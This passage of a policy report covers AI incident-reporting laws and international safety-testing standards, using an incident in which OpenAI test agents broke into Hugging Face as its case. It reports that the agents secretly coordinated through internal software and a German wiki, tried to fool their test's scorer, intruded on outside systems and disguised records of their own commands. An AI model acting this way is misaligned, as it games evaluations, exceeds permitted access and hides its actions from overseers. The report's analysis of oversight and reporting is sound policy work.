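California's reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), while the European code's begins when the company learns that its model was involved. The amount of detail required also differs. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement and whether the model was in internal use, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The European code also requires updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days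 of resolution.

### The Hugging Face break-in

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt joined them from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and used AI tools to analyse about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

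OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each was meant to work alone, and some had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages through shared internal software, and many of them looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and they seem to have done so more to find out how the scorer worked than to steal the answers.

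OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents that were using the internal software as a message board and as a route through the network, but decided that the test could continue.
- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that agents had taken over the software, and shut it down. Testing resumed on 7 July.
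- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach.
- **19–20 July:** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, connected it to the breach and told Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI made its role public.

The table shows how each regime would treat the break-in, with deadlines counted from 20 July.

| Regime | In force in July 2026? | Did the break-in count? | Report due |
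|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Not a law | Yes, as an incident | None |
| EU Act and code | Yes, but without powers of enforcement | Probably | 25 July |
| California | Yes | No, according to state officials | 4 August, if it had counted |
| New York | No | Probably not, as the definition is the same | 23 July, if the law had applied |

The OECD's definition covers harm that occurs while a developer is still building a system, and it treats an organisation's finances and reputation as property. The OECD's online monitor also labelled the event an incident in *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026), though software generates these labels and they are not the OECD's official view. It is less clear whether the incident was serious, since nobody was injured and the known financial damage was small.

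OpenAI has signed the European code, so the five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach seems the most relevant. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The reporting duty applies only to models on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* pointed out, but an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so the duty to report may depend on whether that model was on the European market and how much it contributed.

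The AI Office could not enforce the European duties until 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It later sent questions to OpenAI, and to Anthropic about a model that had entered three outside organisations' systems. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews story. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

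A deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative view in July. Three of the four kinds of reportable event require harm that had not happened. For the fourth, the agents may have used deception in a test not designed to elicit it, but it would be hard to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

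Some of the best evidence of deception came later, on 26 August, when Wijk and colleagues published their finding that the agents had studied how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records they assessed, agents had successfully disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale. OpenAI might have been unable to say within 15 days whether the event met California's definition. As Arnold and Llerena argued, incident reports are supposed to produce this sort of information, so a law should not require developers to have it before they report.

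OpenAI publicly disclosed the link between its agents and the breach a day after finding it, earlier than any of the deadlines would have required. A report would have been more useful on 27 June. A 72-hour deadline from that day would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems. California's 15 days would have ended on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. But none of the laws clearly covered what happened in June, because it was still a hazard. OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

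Another case that became public in September more clearly crossed a border. OpenAI's agents had used a dormant German wiki to pass messages to each other, leaving roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers discovered the posts. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission, whose spokesperson would not say when it had arrived. The Next Web noted that the European code sets no obvious deadline for reporting such misbehaviour if it causes no measurable harm. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on a further incident, known as RubyGems.

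### What an international system could borrow

A working system needs a trigger, a severity scale, a first notice, a follow-up report, a confidential channel and a way to publish lessons. Nuclear safety, public health and aviation have tried versions of all six, with mixed results.

The best model for deciding when a country must report an AI incident is probably the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which countries rewrote after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Health officials ask whether an event's impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO. Officials can usually answer them before they know the event's cause.

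An AI version might replace the last two questions with whether the event reached systems outside the company and whether a safeguard failed. The same rule of two would then give these results:

| Question | 27 June alarm | Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the harm serious? | No | Arguable | No |
| Was the behaviour unexpected? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it reach systems outside the company? | No | Yes | Yes |
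| Did a safeguard fail? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report due? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If every unexpected shortcut in a test required a notice, there would be so many reports that officials could easily miss an important one. METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Minor cases could go into a monthly summary, and only cases in which an agent reached outside systems or defeated the main containment would need an immediate notice.

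The health rules give a country 48 hours to assess an event and then 24 hours to notify the WHO. They worked only partly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, the WHO learned of the cluster of cases in Wuhan from a statement on the city health commission's website. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January, although the rules allow 24 hours for a reply. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the regulations constrained rapid action more than they helped it. Still, the WHO could ask because the rules let it follow up unofficial reports. An AI body would need the same power, since outsiders found the German wiki, and Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

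Nuclear safety offers an example of a reporting trigger that is too narrow. The Soviet Union said nothing in public about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted a convention on early notification. It requires a country to tell others immediately, directly or through the IAEA, about an accident whose radioactive release could cross a border and matter for safety in another country.

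In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported a release. Two years later, an international team led by Olivier Masson concluded that the likely source was in Russia's southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The amounts reaching the rest of Europe were too small to endanger health, so the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident may not have required Russia to report a release. A US–China or UN agreement limited to the gravest AI incidents could similarly leave less severe incidents unreported.

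The event scale that the IAEA developed with the OECD's nuclear agency runs from 1 to 7, and each step is roughly ten times as severe as the last. Its most useful feature for AI is that an event can reach level 3 without hurting anyone, if enough of a plant's layers of protection have failed. An AI scale could score harm and safeguard failure separately. The Hugging Face break-in would score fairly low on harm and high on safeguard failure, which is more informative than an average of the two.

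The nuclear scale was a poor guide during the Fukushima accident of 2011. Japan first rated the accident at level 4, then raised it to level 5 after six days and level 7 after a month. This matched Chernobyl's rating, although Japan estimated that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive material. The IAEA intends the scale for explaining events to the public, and emergency workers do not use it to decide how to respond. A developer should likewise send its first notice of an AI incident without waiting for an agreed score.

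Aviation's strength is its follow-up reporting. Under the Chicago Convention, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft may send representatives. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one, if possible, within a year. But compliance is patchy. The airline association IATA found that investigators had published final reports for only a little over half of the accidents between 2018 and 2023.

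It is harder to decide where an AI incident happened than where an air accident did. The damage in July was on Hugging Face's systems, while most of the evidence was in OpenAI's logs. It would be practical for the developer's home country to lead the investigation, because it can compel the company to hand over records. Affected countries would have a right to take part, so that the home country couldn't easily protect its own industry. The METR investigation had no such legal basis. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which an airline can't do in an air accident investigation. OpenAI also excluded its own investigation and planned remedies, and could redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, and they praised its openness.

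Aviation also has the best-known confidential reporting channel. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach instructions and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports in 1976.

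NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details from reports, alert whoever can fix a problem, and publish the reports in a searchable database. They have received about two million reports. This system would be harder to copy for frontier AI because there are so few developers that readers could often guess which one had filed an anonymous report. It would work better for reports from individual employees, whose names a secretariat could keep from their employer, and for lessons drawn from several companies' reports together.

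### Proposals from 2026

OpenAI has proposed a way to classify incidents both in testing and after release, Axios reported on 21 September 2026. Including testing would cover internal models that European law may miss. Earlier that month, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) described one reporting requirement that OpenAI wants. If a model under development gets around another organisation's security controls and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. OpenAI also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents but has yet to define them.

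The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly require such a notice. The posts on the German wiki might not, since an agent may be able to edit a wiki without defeating any security control. The proposal also gives information to the victim but not to other governments, which might need it just as much. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objected that large companies already do everything on OpenAI's wider list, while smaller ones would have to build a department to comply. This objection is stronger against regular audits than against incident notices, which require little work until something goes wrong.

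At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a notification system for incidents significant to global security. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted companies to share complete records of what their agents did. The three proposals could be combined so that governments hear quickly about the gravest incidents, a shared register covers a larger set of incidents, and investigators receive the full records.

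The Paris Declaration comes closest to covering hazards. According to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, its signatories saw value in sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm" as well as news of serious incidents. The June alarm at OpenAI would arguably be such a signal, though the declaration does not define "material".

The United States and China have discussed a much narrower arrangement. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the talks left out American controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Experts interviewed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*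 (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the rivalry and accusations of AI theft.

Accounts of the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi differ. ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reported that the US and China had agreed there to set up a channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Both may be right if the leaders agreed in principle and signed nothing. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

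A channel of this kind could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. It would probably not have carried news of the Hugging Face break-in, in which one American company's agents attacked another American company. The two governments would also have to decide what threatens national security, and each has reasons to keep quiet about its failures. Routinely sharing reports of less sensitive incidents would give officials practice before a serious one occurs.

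### Would reporting make companies more secretive?

Companies may fear that a report will be used against them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident itself, and California's attorney general then announced an investigation. In November 2026 the state sued, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. Another developer's lawyers could conclude that saying as little as possible is safer. Countries can face the same problem. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other governments banned travellers from the region within days.

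Aviation deals with this by separating the search for causes from blame. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. In the United States, litigants can't use the investigators' final report in a suit for damages, but they can still sue the airline and collect their own evidence. The FAA waives penalties for many pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA, though never for crimes or accidents. An AI law could protect incident reports in the same way and still leave companies liable for what their models did. The European Commission has taken a small step in this direction by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

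Reports can also reveal weaknesses that attackers could use. The records of the Hugging Face attack include leaked passwords and flaws in software that other companies use, so Delangue's proposal to share complete records would need safeguards. Aviation partly solves this problem by having NASA's staff send urgent warnings to whoever can fix the flaw. On 6 July, OpenAI similarly told the maker of its internal software about a flaw that agents had exploited. An AI body could tell the software's maker first, then vetted investigators, and publish the details once a fix is available.

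Too much secrecy, however, would defeat the purpose of reporting incidents. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and that even the versions legislators receive may leave out trade secrets. The state will start publishing a summary in 2027. That may be enough for voters, but a foreign testing institute needs more detail to test for the same fault in its own laboratory.

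The hardest objection to answer is that a duty to report discourages companies from looking for problems. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their work might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in, and that this concern had affected some of their drafting decisions. Arnold and Llerena warned that if only a risk assessment can trigger a report, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, a company has a reason to do it badly or skip it.

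Airlines have less choice than AI companies about whether to look for safety problems. Large passenger aircraft must carry flight recorders, and international rules require their operators to analyse flight data routinely under programmes that protect crews from punishment. An equivalent rule for AI would require companies to keep complete logs of their agents' actions and to monitor the agents during testing and internal use. Penalties would be heavier for failing to monitor than for problems a company finds and reports. Lehane has endorsed mandatory monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

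Regulators would also have to be careful when comparing AI developers. NASA warns that its reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to file them. If governments ranked developers by number of reported incidents, they would penalise the ones that monitor their models most closely.

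## What would shared expectations for safety testing require?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had good reason to run such a test, but no international agreement covered how to isolate the agents, who else should check the results, or what score should lead to extra safeguards.

A testing minimum would settle these points by stating a *safety-testing expectation* for each.

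### From risk to decision

A minimum standard for testing would start with a list of risk domains, the kinds of serious harm that every frontier developer must test for. OpenAI's blueprint for a US federal law, the EU code and the Paris Declaration share three domains: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. The blueprint also covers misalignment and progress towards recursive self-improvement. The body could begin with the three shared domains and let countries add others, such as harmful manipulation, which the EU code covers.

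For each domain, members would agree on a *threat model*, a description of who might cause the harm, what skills and money they have, and how an AI model would help them. The threat model determines which tests matter. An AI model that saves an expert toxicologist an afternoon is less worrying than one that lets a novice do the expert's work, and a test with only expert users would not show the difference. For loss of control, the AI model is itself the threat, so the threat model would describe the abilities it would need, such as being able to disable its monitoring.

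A capability threshold then links the threat model to a test result. Testers seldom find everything a model can do, so the threshold should be somewhat below the level at which members expect serious harm. A second, lower *alert level* would save work, because models that score below it on a short screening test would not need the full set of tests. Both levels have to be tied to a specific edition and setup of the test, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate.

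Tests should take place before staff start using a model, before its release, and after major changes. Testing before internal use matters because an unreleased research model did most of the hacking in July. A major change could be a new tool, further training, or anything else that raises the screening score by an agreed amount. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an even earlier step, a risk assessment before a large training run. At that stage an assessor can rely only on forecasts, but the developer has not yet spent the money for the run and may find it easier to change its plans.

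Evaluators need access to at least two versions of a model: one without safeguards, to measure what the model can do, and the one customers will get, to test how well the safeguards hold. They also need the model's written reasoning and complete logs, or they can't tell whether it solved a task honestly. They should be able to retrain open-weight models too, because anyone who downloads one can do so.

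A tester's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it and who controls what it publishes. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that the companies select. This is overstated, because national institutes also test models, though mostly with the developer's consent. A minimum requirement could be that the developer proposes several qualified testers and the national authority picks one. The developer could still pay, through a fund that the authority runs.

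The testers would use the reporting form described earlier, adding whether the model crossed a threshold and what they could not do for lack of time or access. The international body's role would end with the report. Each national authority would decide what follows under its own law, and two authorities could reach different decisions after reading the same report.

### An example for cyberattack

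The figures in this sample entry are illustrative.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A small criminal group with ordinary skills uses the model to break into an organisation such as a hospital |
| Alert level | The model solves 20% of the tasks in a short screening test |
| Capability threshold | The model completes a simulated break-in without human help in at least 15 of 50 attempts, at a stated computing budget |
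| Timing | Before staff use it as an agent; before release; after any change that raises the screening score by 5 points; at least every six months |
| Access | One version without safeguards and one as released; reasoning and logs; 20 working days |
| Test conditions | Isolated computers, no internet connection, live monitoring, and a person who can stop the test |
| Tester | A national AI institute, or a laboratory that the institute has inspected |
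| Report | Full version to national authorities; public summary with the score, setup and uncertainty |
| Decision | Each national authority, under its own law |

The more attempts a test includes, the less often luck decides the result. Suppose the threshold were 3 successes in 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 20% would reach it by luck in about 32% of tests, and one with a true rate of 40% would miss it in about 17%. With a threshold of 15 successes in 50 attempts, these errors would fall to about 6% and 5%. Running five times as many attempts costs more, but with only 10, developers and authorities would often argue about whether a result was due to luck.

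A model that crossed the threshold would go on to the second part of the test, in which specialists try to get the same help from the version with safeguards. If they failed after a fixed number of hours, an authority might still accept the release. It might refuse an open-weight release of the same model, since users could remove the safeguards.

The minimum should include test conditions because tests can endanger outsiders, as they did at OpenAI and in UK AISI's July test of Mythos 5. But isolating a model from the internet may make its score too low, because it can't use online tools that a real attacker would have. Testers can reduce this problem by copying useful websites and software into the isolated system.

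### How far existing texts go

| Part | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) | OpenAI's blueprint (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Each company identifies severe risks | Four named risks, and a process for finding others | Cyberattack, weapons, loss of control, misalignment, self-improvement |
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own | Each company sets and justifies its own | Government sets thresholds for which models to test and when to test again |
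| Timing | Before deployment; before and during training as appropriate | During development, before sale and afterwards | Before public release; periodic assessments that include internal use |
| Access | Not specified | Enough for a sound test, including versions with few safeguards | Not specified in detail |
| Tester | Company considers outside evaluators | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | CAISI, and assessors that CAISI certifies |
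| Decision | Company | Company, subject to the AI Office's powers under the AI Act | Company, after CAISI's recommendations |

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. By METR's count, twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025.

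Outsiders could check companies against these frameworks, but companies can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a full account of its safety tests. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. A shared minimum standard specifying what Google had to publish, and when, would have made the dispute easier to settle.

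The European code is much more detailed, though it lets companies set their own risk thresholds. They must explain why they consider a risk acceptable, and they may not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. They can do without outside evaluators if a model is similar to one that has already proved safe, or if they search early for qualified evaluators and find none. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but it weakens the requirement for outside evaluation.

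OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and equipment. CAISI would test the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. OpenAI's *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* describes CAISI's role as that of an independent evaluator rather than a regulator. The developer would make the release decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them.

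This arrangement would work only if CAISI could finish on time. If it missed its legal deadline, for instance because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI's concern is understandable, because a slow office could delay a useful product for months. But if Congress cut CAISI's budget, it would also reduce testing without voting to do so. A developer could also shorten the time for testing by supplying the model late. A shared minimum could start the testing period only when testers have the access they need, and require a short set of priority tests even when the full evaluation is late.

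In 2024, Belfield expected national rules to go further over time. Companies would first share their own test results, then institutes would run independent tests, and eventually regulators might decide whether to authorise a release. Regulators could ask for more tests, better safeguards or further training. A minimum standard for testing would work whether or not regulators had this power, because the same report can inform a recommendation or a refusal.

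### How national institutes get access now

CAISI tests models with their developers' agreement. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

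An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 added a separate route for models with advanced hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs agencies to build a classified test. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or clearance.

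CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models, and other countries would have to rely on American results from a classified test they can't inspect.

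In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres act as assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. Several of these centres already have secure facilities, and they don't depend on developers for money. An extra assessor would add time to a process with only a 30-day window.

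OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made further voluntary promises on 29 September by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

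CAISI has become less secure. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead officials to alter or suppress findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. In June the House science committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal mandate would help, but it would protect CAISI's findings only if it required the centre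 to publish them.

According to the Associated Press, UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's $10 million budget. It is part of Britain's technology department and has also relied on agreements with developers since its creation in 2023. OpenAI says the two institutes' tests have improved its systems, including its safeguards against biological misuse. Voluntary testing can therefore be useful, but a developer that expects a bad result can withhold a model or give testers less time.

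The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. The office can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it if the company's information is insufficient or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. As a last resort, the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. But these powers, like the duty to report incidents, might not cover a research model that never leaves its developer's computers.

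### How countries accept each other's chemical tests

Countries can share test results despite these differences. Chemical regulators also have different powers, but since 1981 they have accepted each other's safety data through an OECD system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. Before then, a company that sold a pesticide in several countries often had to repeat the same animal tests in each.

The system depends on about 150 common test guidelines, which specify, for example, how to measure whether a substance harms fish or irritates skin. Laboratories in several countries usually try out a new method before the OECD adopts it.

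Laboratories must also follow *good laboratory practice*, a set of rules about how they organise and record a study. They write a plan before they begin, put one person in charge, keep the raw data, and have the study checked by staff who did not work on it. Governments adopted such rules after American officials discovered in the 1970s that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest toxicology firms, had falsified studies used to approve many products. The rules make fraud and carelessness easier to find, but they don't improve a poor test method.

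National inspectors visit the laboratories and audit selected studies. Teams from other countries evaluate the inspectors, so governments don't have to rely on each other's assurances that inspections are strict.

If a laboratory has met these conditions, every member must accept its data without demanding a repeat of the same test. The system also includes countries outside the OECD, such as India, Brazil and South Africa. Members can still ask for other tests and make their own decisions about a product. For example, the EU withdrew approval of the weedkiller atrazine in 2004 because of groundwater contamination, while the United States continued to allow it.

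In 2019 the OECD estimated that its chemicals work saved governments and industry more than €309 million a year, after costs, largely by avoiding duplicate tests. The OECD was assessing its own programme, but avoiding repeat tests does save money and laboratory animals. The savings for AI would probably be smaller, because companies release far fewer frontier models than chemicals. In AI testing, skilled testers and time before release are scarcer than money.

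Parts of such a system exist for AI. The Network's guidance is an early step towards common test guidelines, and its advice on logs and repeated runs resembles good laboratory practice. No one yet inspects AI testing laboratories on behalf of other countries, and no government has to accept another's results. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) proposed that the UN provide templates for mutual recognition while existing standards bodies continue the technical work. They argued that countries' rules can work together without being identical.

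Copying the OECD's pace would be a mistake, however. A new chemical guideline can take years to agree, but the substance doesn't change in that time. Because AI systems can change quickly, a test result would need an expiry date, and its recognition would lapse earlier if the developer made a major change.

### One model in three countries

Suppose a developer wants to release a model in countries A, B and C. Each country could run a full test campaign of, say, 600 tester-days. Alternatively, A could run one campaign under agreed rules, and B and C could recognise it after smaller checks of their own. Each would repeat a sample of A's tasks and test matters specific to its own country, such as local languages or the software in its power grid.

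| Work, in tester-days | Three full campaigns | One recognised campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Main tests | 3 × 600 = 1,800 | 600 |
| Extra records for B and C | 0 | 60 |
| Share of the cost of inspecting A's laboratory | 0 | 20 |
| Repeating a sample of A's tasks | 0 | 2 × 40 = 80 |
| Local tests | Included above | 2 × 50 = 100 |
| **Total** | **1,800** | **860** |

Recognition saves 940 days, or about 52%. If B and C each spent *x* days checking, the total would be 680 + 2*x*, which reaches 1,800 only when *x* is 560. Recognition can therefore save time even if countries distrust each other enough to do much more checking.

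The developer also benefits, because it has to set up full access only once instead of three times, and fewer people see the version without safeguards. B's authority might still require stronger protection against hacking than A's, and C's might restrict the model to approved customers.

If A's laboratory found that the model had crossed the cyber threshold, B and C would need to know before the release date. The agreement should therefore require A to send all three authorities the full report at the same time. It should also cover what happens if B repeats the sample and gets a clearly different result. A reasonable rule would be to suspend recognition for that domain until the two laboratories find the cause.

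### What the Appia Foundation would add

Governments would also need a way to judge whether a private laboratory had followed the rules. Conformity assessment serves this purpose, but AI standards often use general wording. If a standard requires "adequate" elicitation, one assessor may accept a day of testing with default settings and another may expect three weeks of specialist work.

The Appia Foundation's criteria are meant to fill this gap, and OpenAI describes them as open specifications in separate modules. A hypothetical criterion for elicitation might require a record of every setup the testers tried and evidence that more effort had stopped raising the score. Two assessors could agree on details like these.

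The modules would let companies reuse evidence. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic assistant from one company, and the assistant runs on a second company's model in a third company's data centre. An assessor could check each part against its own criteria, and the hospital would not have to investigate the model and the data centre again. The hospital would still need a test of the whole assistant, because parts that are safe separately can fail together.

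Appia's criteria would not show that a particular assessor is competent. In other industries, national accreditation bodies check whether laboratories meet a standard for competence in testing, and agreements between those bodies allow a certificate from one country to be accepted in another. AI testing could use the same arrangement if accreditation bodies hired people who understand frontier models.

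Companies might also write criteria they can easily pass. OpenAI takes part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI and a NIST consortium, and it helped found both the Frontier Model Forum and Appia. Its experience is useful in each, but one company could help write the standard, the criteria and the industry guidance that assessors consult. Governments that rely on Appia's work should check a sample of assessments themselves.

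### Would shared tests make countries less safe?

An international minimum for safety testing can become a maximum in practice. Developers may do only what it requires, and officials who would have asked for more may find it hard to explain why it isn't enough. Companies could also lobby against any additional national test as a barrier to trade.

The usual reply is to set a shared minimum and let each country add its own tests, as B and C did in the example. The chemical system works this way. Its members can't demand that a test be repeated, but they can ask for a different one. The agreement should state explicitly that countries may add tests. If every country added many, the savings would shrink, but a test that several countries have added separately is a good candidate for the next edition of the minimum.

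Shared errors are a more serious problem. If three countries rely on one testing campaign and it misses a dangerous ability, all three will be wrong. If each campaign had a 20% chance of missing the ability and three campaigns failed independently, the chance that all three missed it would be 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Campaigns that use the same methods don't fail independently, though. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 20% comes from a blind spot in the shared method, such as a set of tools that doesn't suit the model. Repeating the campaign can't correct that half, so three full campaigns would still miss the ability about 10% of the time. Now suppose A runs one full campaign, and B and C each run a small check with a different method that would miss the ability 60% of the time. If these failures are independent, all three would miss it about 7% of the time (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6), which is less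 often than three identical campaigns would.

This supports rotating the methods and the laboratories. The body could change part of the test set each year, let a different institute lead each campaign, and reserve some of the budget for testers who ignore the standard method and look for what it misses. Rotation also helps against models that recognise familiar tests, but it makes scores harder to compare over time, so part of the test set has to stay the same.

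Few countries can currently do safety testing. Camelli and de Mooij noted that many have no infrastructure for it at all, and cited ITU figures that put the number of countries without a large AI computing centre at more than 150. If Britain, the United States and the EU did the testing and everyone else accepted the results, most members would be unable to tell whether to trust them.

Countries could pool their money and staff. If ten governments each paid $3 million a year, their joint laboratory would have three times CAISI's budget. Smaller contributions would also be useful. Kenya, for example, wrote new tasks for the Network's third joint exercise without leading any of the tests. A country with no laboratory could send staff to join inspections of other countries' laboratories, which takes much less computing power than running a laboratory.

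Money would not guarantee access, however. A developer might let one trusted institute test a model without its safeguards but refuse a laboratory with staff from ten countries, since each additional government increases the risk of a leak. The pooled laboratory could instead send its staff to work at an institute that already has access. They would see the tests and logs, and could tell their governments whether the report was accurate without bringing the model back to their countries.

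## What legal form, membership and decision rules could the body have?

A shared test or a pooled laboratory needs an organisation that can hire staff, hold money and adopt a text. States can set one up quickly if they ask little of each other. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement a year later. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, noted that the agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect.

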